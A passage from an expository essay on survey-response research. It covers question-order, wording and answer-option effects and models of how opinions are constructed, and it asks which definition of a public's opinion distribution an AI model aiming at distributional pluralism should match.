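The other experiment was about abortion. In an American survey of 1979, 61% of people thought that a woman should be able to have a legal abortion "if she is married and does not want any more children". When this question came after one about "a strong chance of serious defect in the baby", 48% thought so. Stark and colleagues found lower support with this order in 13 of their 14 samples, all except the one from Japan. The drop ranged from 3 points in Sweden to 21 in Germany, and in one of the two American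 samples it was small enough to be chance. Reversing the order had almost no effect on answers about the defect.

The question about the married woman has the same wording in either position, but people may understand it differently. When it follows the question about a defect, they may assume it concerns a healthy pregnancy, which would change its meaning. Or not wanting more children may seem a weaker reason for abortion when compared with a defect. Both explanations only work if people consider a defect the better reason, but the effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people accepted the two reasons about equally. No one has established the cause, so it is unclear how much of the effect is error.

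Question order seems more likely to have changed the meaning of a question in an experiment on driving that Kalton and Schuman describe. When a question about driving standards in general came first, 34% of people said that standards had fallen, compared with 27% when it followed a question about younger drivers. The order affected only people aged 45 or over, among whom the gap was 12 points. They may have taken the general question to exclude the young drivers they had just criticized.

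Earlier questions can also change how people report facts. In an American crime survey, a random half of the sample answered a long series of questions about safety and the police before saying whether they had been victims of crime. That half reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than the other half. Placing a few unrelated questions in between may remove some order effects. Kalton and Schuman mention early results in which the abortion effect seemed to disappear when the two questions were separated.

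### The answers on offer

In February 1976, Krosnick and Schuman's respondents said whether the penalties for using marijuana should be "more strict, or less strict than they are now". About 10% said the penalties should stay the same when the question didn't offer that answer, compared with 23% when it did. Kalton and Schuman cite experiments in which offering a middle option raised the share of people choosing it by 10 to 20 points in one series and 15 to 49 points in another, all well beyond sampling error.

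A middle option narrows the spread of answers because it draws people away from both ends. Presser and Schuman found that it drew people from each side in proportion to that side's size, so the balance between the two sides stayed the same. When that holds, a researcher could drop the middle answers and compare the rest. But the balance changed in two of the three comparable experiments that Kalton and others published in 1980.

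Offering the middle option is best thought of as changing the question's meaning, because someone who is content with the present penalties has no accurate answer if the only choices are stricter and less strict. The same applies to Pew's question about AI, where 37% of people answered "equally concerned and excited". Without this option, some of them would presumably have chosen "more concerned than excited", raising that answer's share above 52%.

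Changing the order of the options leaves their content the same, and its effects are usually smaller. When people read the options on paper or on a card from the interviewer, they have a slight tendency to choose the first one. The evidence is mixed when the options are read aloud. Some early experiments found that people favored the last option they heard, and others found almost no effect. In a set of experiments with four simple questions, the first option gained about 2 points, which was barely distinguishable from chance.

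Answer order seems to matter more when the options are long and read aloud. In late 1982, interviewers asked Krosnick and Schuman's respondents whether oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. About 15% chose the 15-year prediction when they heard it first, and 28% when they heard it last. In a question on whether divorce should be easier to obtain, be harder to obtain, or "stay as it is now", reading the middle option last instead of second changed the results by 7 or 8 points. Pew rotates "excited" and "concerned" but always puts the balanced answer last, so any effect of coming last remains in its topline.

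A list of options also suggests what kind of answer to give. Schuman and Presser asked people what they most preferred in a job. With five options on a card, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. When people answered in their own words, only 21.3% gave an answer comparable to the first option and 1.8% to the second. Nearly 60% of the free answers didn't fit any of the five options. Some of the 38-point gap on accomplishment may come from how the researchers decided which free answers were comparable. But even a new list based on what people had said covered only 58% of the free answers.

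### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Survey questions can also lead people to give opinions on things they know nothing about. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati gave people in the area the statement "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed" and asked whether they agreed or disagreed. The act did not exist, but a third of respondents gave an opinion (Capital Research Center, *Deception & Misdirection*), and those who did were about evenly split (Brookings, *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*).

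Later polls have found much the same thing. Bishop and colleagues asked about a fictitious "1995 Social Security Reform Act", and 22% to 25% gave an opinion, according to Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion*. In Britain, YouGov reused the fictitious Public Affairs Act, and Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports that 9% wanted to repeal it and 9% did not. In an American poll reported by HuffPost, 12% took each side on an invented law about Ukraine. The surveys differ too much in method to show a trend, but one would expect even splits from people who are guessing.

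People stop guessing evenly once the question contains a clue. In 1995 *The Washington Post* told people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act. This time 43% gave an opinion, and Democrats sided with Clinton while Republicans did not. Adding Clinton's name had made the question partly about him.

Schuman and Presser asked about two real but obscure bills in 1978 and 1979, and 31% of people gave an opinion on one and 26% on the other. When the question included an explicit "no opinion" option, the share fell to 10% or less. So most of those opinions depended on the question not offering an easy way to decline.

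Researchers can also use a filter question, which first asks people whether they have an opinion. Kalton and Schuman report that on ordinary issues, a filter typically adds 20 to 25 percentage points to the share without an opinion, compared with a survey that accepts "don't know" only from people who volunteer it. The increase was much smaller for a very familiar topic. A third of people will give a view on an imaginary act, but this doesn't mean that a third of answers about abortion are also given without a real opinion.

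Filters seldom change the topline among people who give an opinion. The people a filter removes may hold much the same views as everyone else, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose a fifth of those who answer an unfiltered question pick yes or no at random, and 70% of the rest say yes. The topline will be 66% yes without the filter and 70% with it. An experiment with 1,000 people would often miss that 4-point gap.

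Wording and answer options are most likely to distort results for real policies that are in the news but few people understand. In *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, Best and McDermott found that reported opinions on the USA Patriot Act, an American security law, varied greatly with the wording and answer options. They attribute this to how little the public knew about the act.

### Whether strong opinions resist wording

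Pollsters long assumed that wording mainly affects the answers of people who don't care much about the issue. Krosnick and Schuman tested this by following each question with another about how strongly people felt, how certain they were, or how important the issue was to them. In 15 of the 31 comparisons, wording had a larger effect on people with weaker opinions, as expected, and in the other 16 it had a larger effect on people with stronger ones.

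In December 1983, the gap between the "forbid" and "allow" wordings was 17.0 points among people who were very certain of their view and 18.9 among those who found the issue difficult. In April 1984, it was 21.7 points among people with strong feelings, and there was no gap among the rest. The first abortion experiment did fit the expected pattern of a smaller gap among people who were certain, with 10 points for them and 28 for the others, but the two groups differed little in three repeats.

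The middle option was the one consistent exception. When it was offered in a question on marijuana penalties, the share choosing it rose by 23 percentage points among people with weaker feelings but only 10 points among those with strong feelings. Two other experiments had similar results. This makes sense if people with strong feelings tend to have more extreme views, as other research has found.

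The oil question shows that whether very certain people are less affected by answer order can depend on the measure. Hearing the prediction of shortage last raised its share from 8% to 17% among people who were very certain, and from 29% to 47% among the others. The effect in percentage points was twice as large for the less certain group. But the odds of choosing that prediction rose by a similar factor in both groups, about 2.4 and 2.2, and Krosnick and Schuman's statistical test compares odds. The change in points is what matters for matching a topline. But across the 31 comparisons, which are also counted in points, people with strong opinions were not generally less affected.

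These results mean that a researcher can't avoid wording effects simply by choosing subjects on which people say they feel strongly. The results don't rule out some protection from strong opinions, because one follow-up question is a crude measure of how firmly someone holds a view, and people answered it after the wording had already influenced them.

### Comparisons between groups

Because toplines are so sensitive, experienced survey analysts often rely on comparisons instead. If a wording adds ten points to support in every group, the differences between groups stay the same. Stark and colleagues found strong support for this approach when they compared countries' toplines in one order with their toplines in the other. The correlations for their four questions were between 0.91 and 0.99. A researcher ranking countries by how favorable they were to legal abortion would have reached nearly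 the same conclusion with either order. Comparisons aren't enough for distributional pluralism, which requires a model to match the percentages themselves.

Changing a question's wording or format can also change the differences between groups. Men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement when Schuman and Presser offered their list of job qualities, but the difference disappeared when people answered in their own words. Reversing the statement about crime also changed how answers varied with education.

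## How people construct an opinion when asked

When the order of two questions changes the results, at least some people can't be reporting a stored answer. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several accounts of what people do instead. In all of them, people construct many answers on the spot, but the accounts differ on how much of an opinion people had beforehand.

### Four steps from question to answer

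The best-known account appeared in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000). Effortmark's *Book review* lists its four components as comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. A person works out what the question is about, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and fits that judgment to one of the available answers. The answer can vary at every step. Tourangeau and Rasinski had used nearly the same scheme in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988) to explain how earlier questions affect answers to later ones.

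Comprehension varies most when the subject is unfamiliar. In one of Tourangeau and Rasinski's experiments, people gave their view of the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. When the question came right after a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% favored the bill and 17.5% opposed it. After neutral questions, 12.5% favored it and 25% opposed it. Apparently the inflation questions led some people to infer that the bill was meant to fight inflation. When the same questions were scattered through the questionnaire, only 8.8% favored it, presumably because people no longer saw a connection.

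Retrieval varies because people recall only some of their beliefs about abortion when an interviewer asks. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe this step as a kind of sampling that favors whatever is easiest to recall, which may not be what matters most to the person. In another of their experiments, people who had just answered four questions on women's rights were more supportive of legal abortion than people who had answered four on traditional values. A group that had answered neutral questions fell in between. Some people can skip the search because they remember an opinion they have already formed, such as being against abortion.

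At the judgment step, people weigh what they have recalled, often against some standard of comparison. In a study that Fritz Strack and colleagues published in 1985, people who recalled happy events rated their present lives as less happy than did people who recalled unhappy ones, perhaps because the present seemed dull by comparison. The effect reversed when people recalled the events vividly and in detail, because the memories then seemed to affect their mood instead of serving as a standard of comparison.

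The last step is to choose an answer. Someone with a clear judgment may still hesitate between 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale. People may also change an answer because of how it would look. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that a moderate supporter of abortion rights who has given several pro-choice responses in a row may give a pro-life answer to avoid looking like an extremist.

This account can explain an effect in either direction, which is a weakness. An earlier question may move later answers towards it or away from it, and Tourangeau and Rasinski admit that they often can't predict which. The account also leaves open whether people have opinions before the interview. Tourangeau and Rasinski think they do, and regard attitudes as lasting structures in memory. A person whose beliefs never change could still give different answers by recalling a different part of them each time.

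### Sampling from conflicting considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, doubt that most people have a settled opinion on the specific issues that surveys ask about. In their model, people instead hold a collection of "considerations", which are reasons for favoring one side or the other. The model assumes that most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues, and that they answer a question by averaging the considerations in their mind at that moment. It also assumes that chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, although those a person has thought about recently are more likely to.

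Suppose a person has seven considerations in favor of a policy and three against, all equally likely to come to mind. If only one comes to mind, the person will answer "for" with probability 0.7. If three different ones come to mind, the person will answer "for" when at least two of them are favorable. There are 120 ways to pick three considerations out of ten. In 35 of them all three are favorable, and in 63 exactly two are, so the probability of answering "for" is 98 ÷ 120, or about 0.82. If p is the probability of answering "for", the chance of giving different answers on two occasions is 2p(1 − p).

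| Considerations that come to mind | Chance of answering "for" | Chance of a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 3 | 82% | 30% |
| 5 | 92% | 15% |

The same model can explain why question order matters. Suppose an earlier question makes each of the three opposing considerations twice as likely to come to mind as each of the seven favorable ones. A person who thinks of just one consideration will then answer "for" with probability 7 ÷ 13, or about 0.54. That is 16 percentage points lower than before, even though the person's considerations haven't changed.

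The example also shows why a poll's topline is hard to interpret. In a public made up entirely of such people, everyone has more reasons for the policy than against it, yet only 70% would answer "for" if each thought of one consideration, and 82% if each thought of three. Zaller and Feldman advise reading polls as a balance of considerations instead of a count of true attitudes. They also write that if 55% of Americans approve of the president, then 55% are positive on balance, but the example shows that this does not follow from their model.

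### What people had in mind when they answered

Zaller and Feldman tested the model with a 1987 telephone survey by the American National Election Studies. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and 360 in June, and asked whether the government should guarantee jobs, provide more services and do more to help black Americans. One randomly assigned group answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other group had to "stop and think" by saying what came to mind about the main ideas in the question before they answered it. Coders then recorded which side each remark favored.

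The evidence supported the first assumption fairly well. Depending on the question, 36% to 48% of those who explained their answers afterwards showed some ambivalence, for example by making remarks on both sides. Among those who had to stop and think, about 75% did. The higher figure is probably more accurate, since people who have just given an answer tend to mention only the reasons for it.

People with conflicting considerations also changed their answers more often. Among those who spoke after answering, 87% to 96% of people whose remarks all favored one side gave the same answer in May and June, compared with 50% to 59% of people whose remarks were evenly balanced. These figures are close to the 100% and 50% that the model predicts, but each evenly balanced group had only 7 to 11 people. The remarks may also have followed from the answers, since people who switch sides will naturally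 give reasons for the new side. That objection has less force for people who spoke before answering, and the relationship was weaker among them: 73% to 88% of those with one-sided remarks gave the same answer both times, compared with 54% to 63% of those with balanced remarks. Zaller and Feldman attribute the difference to coding errors.

People can give inconsistent answers without feeling torn. One teacher strongly favored more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Conflict between a person's remarks in the two interviews predicted whether their answer would change, but conflicting remarks within a single interview barely did.

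The model failed its most direct test. If more considerations lead to steadier answers, as in the table, then people who had to stop and think should have answered more consistently between May and June. Zaller and Feldman compared the two groups on three questions at three levels of political awareness. In eight of the nine comparisons, the correlation between the May and June answers was lower in the stop-and-think group. Extra thought did seem to help the most politically aware 40% of people, whose general ideology had twice as much effect on their answers in the stop-and-think group as in the other group. Among the least aware 40%, ideology had no more effect in the stop-and-think group, and possibly less.

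A flaw in the design makes the failure hard to interpret. Only the group that explained its answers afterwards was explicitly offered the option of saying they had no interest in the issue. Among the least aware people, 38% of that group gave no opinion, compared with 4% of the stop-and-think group. The group that explained its answers afterwards had therefore lost many of the people most likely to be inconsistent. Zaller and Feldman also mention experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which asking people to explain their attitudes made the attitudes they stated a worse guide to their behavior. Wilson's explanation is that people asked for reasons recall arguments and neglect feelings. If that is right, thinking longer can replace one unrepresentative sample of considerations with another.

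An experiment that Tourangeau and colleagues reported in 1989 gave the model better support. Question order mainly affected people who said that an issue was important to them and that they had mixed feelings about it. According to Zaller and Feldman, the effect in these groups averaged 19 points and reached 36 points for defense spending. People can feel strongly about an issue and still have strong reasons on both sides, which may explain why Krosnick and Schuman found that strong feelings gave little protection against wording effects.

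### Preferences that depend on the method of asking

Psychologists who study decisions reached a similar conclusion from experiments with gambles. In standard economic theory, a person who prefers one bet to another should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, suspected that people use different information when they choose and when they set a price. They tested this with pairs of bets like these:

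- a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of the students, or 73%, asked a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

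Random error can't explain this pattern. In 42.5% of responses across all pairs, people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and only 3.1% of responses showed the opposite mismatch. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each person has one true preference and sometimes misreports it. No combination of preferences and error rates fitted the data, and the closest would have made the two mismatches equally common. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money after lengthy instructions, and reversals were still frequent.

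Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview transcript from one participant whose answers were consistent under each method. The participant chose the safer bet over the riskier one all three times, but priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. A survey researcher would call both measures reliable, but they rank the bets in opposite orders. An experimenter could take points from such a person indefinitely by selling them the riskier bet for 550, exchanging it for the safer bet they prefer, and buying that back for 400, for a profit of 150 points each round. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 participants who had reversed their preferences. Nine changed at least one answer, some only after hearing about this trick, and two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt.

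Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards too little. This inflates the price of a bet with a large prize. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds.

Reversals also occur with questions of public policy. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment about two highway safety programs, one of which would save more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. A pollster could therefore report a large majority for that program or almost no support for it, depending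 on the method.

Describing the same outcomes differently can have a similar effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called framing. In a 1981 experiment, they told people about a disease expected to kill 600 people and described the same two programs in one of two ways. In one version, 72% preferred a program that would certainly save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. In the other, only 22% preferred a program under which 400 people would certainly die to one with a one-third chance that nobody would.

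Slovic concludes that people often have no "master list" of preferences to consult and instead construct a preference when asked. He limits this claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as a surgical treatment or a new career. Many survey questions about policy seem to be of this kind.

Economists tried hard to make preference reversals disappear. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the experiments, corrected for them, and still found reversals. Later researchers did eliminate reversals in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. This could mean that true preferences emerge once people have a reason to be careful, or that the market taught people to construct them consistently. The distinction matters little for surveys, because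 respondents get no feedback and lose nothing by contradicting themselves.

### A person with more than one answer

If these theories are right, a person may have a distribution of possible answers to a question rather than a single true one. Zaller and Feldman write that most opinions have "both a central tendency and a variance". The person with seven considerations for a policy and three against has no underlying "yes" or "no". A full description of that person's opinion would list the considerations and how easily each comes to mind.

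People who believe opinions are stable can accept much of this. If the mix of considerations stays the same, so does the average answer, so the model fits the findings of Christopher Achen and others that something very stable lies behind noisy answers. Under Alwin's definition, that average is the person's true score. A true attitude with measurement error is therefore very similar to a central tendency with variance, though the two sides use different terms.

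The main disagreement is over what happens when the question changes. In the example, the person's chance of answering "for" was 0.70 with one set of preceding questions and 0.54 with another. Each average would be stable if researchers repeated the same interview, and nothing in the person's mind marks either one as correct. The preference reversals are a harder case because the two methods gave different answers about which bet the person liked better.

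Lacy, in *Does Answering Survey Questions Create Nonseparable Preferences?*, offers evidence that opinions exist before the survey. People first listed the issues that came to mind when they thought about one of eight randomly assigned topics. They then answered questions about 13 political issues, some of which explicitly linked one issue to another, and made a second list for a different topic. The lists at the end were no different from those at the beginning. Lacy concludes that the survey did not construct people's attitudes. The result is evidence against the idea that earlier questions readily change what comes to mind. It is less informative about whether people sample from considerations they already hold, because Zaller and Feldman also assume that the considerations exist before the interview.

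Jenke and King found that repeating the same lead-in question barely reduced instability. This may not contradict the model, which does not clearly predict a large reduction. Suppose half the public has seven considerations for a policy and three against, the other half has the reverse, and each person thinks of just one each time they are asked. Without a lead-in question, 42% of people will change their answer. If a lead-in question doubles the weight of the opposing considerations, that share rises to 50% in the first half and falls to 29% in the second. Overall instability falls by less than 3 points, which an experiment with about 1,000 people could easily miss. The finding does rule out a stronger version of the theory, in which the lead-in question largely determines what people think of next.

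### Answers addressed to someone

These theories mostly treat the respondent as someone trying to report a judgment. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, acknowledges that the cognitive approach has neglected people's motives and the social side of an interview. A theory from the philosophy of language puts these first. J. L. Austin pointed out that people use words to act as well as to describe, as when they promise, greet or insult. Philosophers call such uses speech acts.

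*How We Do Things with Surveys* distinguishes the physical act of answering a poll, such as clicking on an option, from what the person intends by it and from its effect, such as adding to a published percentage. People may intend to report a belief, but they may also want to support their party, annoy a researcher they think is biased, or show what kind of person they are. For example, someone might believe that politicians should accept election results but answer otherwise out of loyalty to a candidate who has just lost.

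On this view, some apparent errors are meaningful answers to a different question. More people tell pollsters they voted than could have done so. In the paper's example, a person has a car accident while rushing to the polling station and never votes. If that person claims to have voted, the answer is false, but it may be a good measure of civic commitment, which is often what the researcher wants to know. A researcher measuring turnout would still get the wrong figure. According to the paper, reporting what one thinks is still almost certainly the most important thing people do in surveys.

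When a survey answer changes, it can be hard to tell whether different thoughts came to mind or the person was using the answer to express something to the interviewer. Zaller and Feldman describe two polls from 1986 on how black Americans rated President Reagan. *The New York Times* found 37% approval. Shortly afterwards, *The Washington Post* found 23%, using black interviewers who told people that the study was about the attitudes of black Americans. Zaller and Feldman think this introduction led people to judge Reagan with their race in mind. But people may instead have wanted to express solidarity to a black interviewer. A study could test this by keeping the introduction but letting people answer privately on a screen. If approval stayed low, the introduction had probably changed what people were thinking about. If it rose, the interviewer's presence had mattered.

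## Four definitions of a population's opinion distribution

The two 1986 polls of black Americans differed by 14 points on President Reagan's approval. A model can't match both with a single set of probabilities, so a researcher who wants it to match black Americans' opinion must choose a target. There are at least four possible targets, and each depends on a different choice by the researcher.

| Target | Meaning for a yes-or-no question | What the researcher must choose |
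|---|---|---|
| Fixed instrument | The share who say yes to one exact version of the question | The version |
| Family average | The average share over a stated list of versions | The list, and how much each version counts |
| Latent opinion | The share whose underlying opinion is yes, after correcting for error | A theory of the errors |
| Considered opinion | The share who would say yes after information and discussion | The information and the form of discussion |

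### One probability for each person

Suppose that person i says yes to a question with probability pᵢ(w). Here w stands for the instrument, including the wording, the preceding questions and the way of asking. In a population of N people, the topline is the average of these probabilities:

P(w) = [p₁(w) + p₂(w) + … + p_N(w)] ÷ N

For a question with more than two answers, the same setup works for each answer, with "yes" meaning that the person chose it. Statisticians have used this model since 1964, when Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker compared each respondent to a coin with its own chance of landing heads. Biemer's *Simple Response Variance* (2004) reviews their work and points out that the model doesn't require anyone to have a true answer. Someone who always says yes has a probability of 1.

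Two different populations can have the same share of yes answers. In the first, 60% of people always say yes and 40% always say no. In the second, everyone says yes with probability 0.6 each time they are asked. The share is 60% in both, but if researchers ask the question twice, nobody in the first population will change their answer, while 48% of the second will (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

A single survey can't tell these publics apart, however many people it includes. According to Biemer, the variance of a topline from a small random sample of n people is P(1 − P) ÷ n, whether the answers come from firm opinions or from chance. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is therefore about 3 points in both publics. Instability alone does not make the target ill-defined, because 60% is a repeatable figure even where nobody has a settled view. A model that answers yes 60% of the time matches both publics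 equally well, although individual people answer that way only in the wavering public.

A second interview reveals how much people really differ from each other. Score each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and let F be the share of people who change their answer. Three facts are enough to work out the difference:

- The variance of the answers is P(1 − P).
- The variance of people's probabilities is the average of pᵢ², minus P².
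- Half of F is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which equals P minus the average of pᵢ².

Adding the last two quantities cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves P − P², which is the first quantity. Therefore:

variance between people = P(1 − P) − F ÷ 2

In the firm public, F is 0 and the variance between people is 0.24, the most that a 60% topline allows. In the wavering public, the variance between people is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. With a 60% topline and the 23% instability that Jenke and King found on average, it is 0.24 − 0.115 = 0.125. Dividing this by the total variance of 0.24 gives a reliability of about 0.52, so roughly half of the variation in answers is between people and the rest is within each person.

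This calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given that person's probability. People who remember and repeat their first answer violate this assumption and seem more reliable than they are. In Biemer's formula for this case, a correlation of r between the chance parts of the two answers multiplies the expected share of changed answers by 1 − r. If r were 0.3, the same 23% would imply a reliability of about 0.32 instead of 0.52.

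The formula also assumes that both interviews use the same instrument. Biemer gives an example from a 1998 rehearsal for the US census, in which 40,519 people answered a question about race twice. The first time, mostly on a paper form, 6.8% chose more than one race. The second time, when an interviewer asked, 3.4% did. Only 8% of people switched between one race and several, but because so few ever chose several, the usual formula gave a reliability of 0.17. A model that allowed different error rates for the form and the interview put the form's reliability at 0.55. That model assumed, among other things, that error rates were equal for Hispanic and non-Hispanic people, which Biemer considers questionable.

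### Answers to one version or to many

The fixed-instrument target requires no theory about what is in people's minds, and sampling error is the main obstacle to measuring it. It suits a researcher who wants to know how people will answer a draft questionnaire. But every version of a question creates a separate target. Rugg found that 75% of respondents opposed speeches against democracy when the question used "allow", and 54% when it used "forbid". Under this definition, both figures are correct, and neither better represents American opinion on free speech.

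A family average deals with this by combining versions. If each of Rugg's wordings counts equally, opposition to the speeches is 64.5%. If the "forbid" wording counts for 80% of the average, opposition is about 58%. The researcher must therefore state the weights as well as the wordings. Pew already averages over a small family when it rotates its answer options, but it uses only one wording.

Researchers who study choices between invented candidates use a similar method. When they estimate support for incumbents, they average people's choices over all the other characteristics in the table, such as party and age. Clayton and colleagues note that traditional survey analysis would hold those characteristics constant instead, and that researchers can weight the average to represent a different mix of situations. In both cases the result depends on a list the researcher drew up.

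Averaging over versions also changes what instability means. Suppose everyone says yes to version A of a question and no to version B. If every interview uses the same version, nobody changes their answer. If a coin toss picks the version for each interview, the topline is 50% and half of the people change their answer between interviews. They aren't answering at random, because each answer can be predicted from the version.

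It is harder to decide which versions belong in the family. Versions that differ only in form seem to belong together, while "jobs" and "good jobs" do not. But survey researchers still disagree about whether "forbid" and "allow" differ in form or meaning, so they would also disagree about whether those versions belong in the same family. Using a family average makes these judgments explicit, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

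### Correcting for error

Someone who believes that opinions are stable may want neither of these targets, since both count people's mistakes along with their opinions. Clayton and colleagues, who treat each answer as a true preference that people sometimes misreport, offer a correction for yes-or-no choices. In the simplest case, everyone misreports with the same probability t, which is below one half, so F = 2t(1 − t). Solving for t gives:

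t = [1 − √(1 − 2F)] ÷ 2

If T is the share who truly prefer yes, the observed topline is P = T(1 − t) + (1 − T)t. Rearranging this gives the correction:

T = (P − t) ÷ (1 − 2t)

Suppose 70% of people say yes in a survey and 23% change their answer when asked again. Then t is about 0.13, and the corrected share is about 77%. The correction always moves a result away from 50%.

Under Zaller and Feldman's account of ambivalence, the figure should stay at 70%. They argue that changed answers can express real considerations, even short-lived ones, so answers that go against a person's usual leaning are not mistakes. If they are right, a model that matched the corrected figure would say yes 7 points too often, but if those answers are mistakes, a model that matched the observed figure would say yes 7 points too rarely.

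The two sides could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to count answers or leanings. In this example, both could accept that 77% of people say yes 87% of the time and that the other 23% say it 13% of the time. Counting answers then gives 70% yes, the average of those probabilities across people, while counting leanings gives 77%, the share of people who lean towards yes.

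Under the classical theory of reliability, the average true score is 70%, not 77%. Alwin's true score is here a person's probability of saying yes, and errors around it average to zero by definition. The correction to 77% needs the stronger assumption that every person's true answer is either yes or no. Clayton and colleagues explain that errors then can't average to zero for each person, since someone whose true answer is yes can only err towards no.

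The result also depends on who makes the errors. Clayton and colleagues mention that people may misreport only one of the two preferences, perhaps because that preference is embarrassing to admit. All the explanations below fit a topline of 70% and an instability of 23%.

| Explanation of the changed answers | Share whose opinion is yes |
|---|---|
| Ambivalent people give real but varying answers | 70% (average answer) |
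| Everyone is equally likely to misreport | 77% |
| Only people who truly favor no misreport | 51% |
| Only people who truly favor yes misreport | 84% |
| 46% of people have no opinion and toss a coin | 87% of those with an opinion |

A third interview would help rule out some of these explanations, but it couldn't distinguish between the two general theories: that both sides misreport at different rates, or that some people hold firm opinions while the rest answer by chance. Each theory has three unknown quantities, and three interviews under identical conditions supply only three independent figures, so either theory can reproduce them exactly.

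For ordinary survey questions, the correction may be much smaller. Clayton and colleagues asked three traditional questions about party and policy twice, about a week apart, and between 86.7% and 97.4% of people repeated their answers. If the observed share is 70%, those rates imply a correction of between half a percentage point and 3 percentage points. The distinction between observed and latent opinion matters most for difficult questions, where it is also least clear that people have a true answer.

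Jenke and King suggest that researchers may sometimes use instability to make this correction, but their explanation of instability doesn't always support it. If people match probabilities, and their beliefs are accurate on average, the share who say yes already equals the share for whom yes is better. Changing 70% to 77% would then introduce an error.

Even a correct theory of errors needs a definition of a correct answer. Biemer discusses this problem for race, which can depend on personal identity. Biemer says that to apply an error model, one must imagine a preferred method of asking that is free of whatever makes answers unstable, and treat the response to it as the person's true race. For opinions, this brings back the problem of choosing an instrument, because a researcher who wanted to avoid choosing between "forbid" and "allow" would still have to say which wording, if either, the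 preferred method uses.

### Opinions after information and discussion

Considered opinion is the answer people would give if they knew more about an issue and had discussed it with others. This definition is attractive when many people know little about the issue, as with the Patriot Act. It is also a reasonable target for an AI system meant to represent people's interests, since few people would want a system to repeat an answer they would take back after five minutes of reading. Organizers of deliberative polls try to measure considered opinion by informing a sample of the public about an issue and giving them time to discuss it.

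For people who have not gone through such a process, considered opinion is a prediction of what they would think if they did. That prediction depends on who writes the briefing, which experts answer questions and who else is in the room, much as a survey answer depends on how the question is worded. Considered opinion can also differ sharply from what the public thinks today, so it is an unsuitable target for predicting a poll or pretesting a questionnaire.

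More thought doesn't guarantee a firmer answer. Stopping to think went with steadier answers in only one of Zaller and Feldman's nine comparisons, which was on government help for black Americans, among the most politically aware respondents. The correlation between their two answers was 0.86 with the extra thought and 0.70 without it, but these groups contained only 45 and 32 people. Zaller and Feldman's task was also much less than a real discussion. Still, people who learn more about an issue may discover good reasons on both sides and waver more. Considered opinion would then also be a distribution of probabilities, and researchers would again have to choose between counting answers and counting leanings.

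### Whether "for a given prompt" settles the target

Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism "for a given prompt", which seems to select the fixed-instrument target. Their definition requires a model to match the human results for each wording, opposing speeches against democracy 75% of the time when the prompt says "allow" and 54% of the time when it says "forbid". It treats the two wordings as different questions, so the human results can differ without contradicting each other, and the public doesn't need to have one opinion about the speeches.

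This is a good defense of the definition's logic, but it also makes the definition more demanding, because a model must reproduce the effects of wording as well as the toplines. A model that opposed the speeches 64.5% of the time under both wordings would match the family average but miss each human result by more than 10 points. That would be a serious failure for a researcher who wants to test questionnaires on a model, because a survey designer needs to know that changing one word may move the result by 20 points.

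The defense works less well outside survey research because a prompt can reproduce only part of a survey instrument. Researchers can include earlier questions and answer options, but they can't easily include the presence of a black interviewer, which may explain some of the difference between the two Reagan polls. If they describe the interviewer in the prompt, the model receives a description that no respondent read.

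People also phrase their questions to a chatbot however they like. Someone might ask whether extremists should be allowed to hold rallies, whether the police should stop them, or what the chatbot thinks about free speech. Nearly all such prompts have never been put to a sample of the public in the same words, a gap that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. The definition still has meaning here, since the public would give some distribution of answers, but no one can check whether the model matches it. Good results on a few hundred survey questions are evidence about other phrasings only if wording has little effect, or if the model reproduces the effects of wording on questions that no survey has tested.

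Matching each wording also gives the user some control over which opinion appears. A user who asks about "allowing" the speeches would get answers opposing them more often than one who asks about "forbidding" them, though both want to know about the same policy. A user could also get a desired answer more often by writing a leading question. Matching each wording accurately simulates how people answer surveys, but it represents the public poorly because the model's apparent opinion would depend partly on who is asking.

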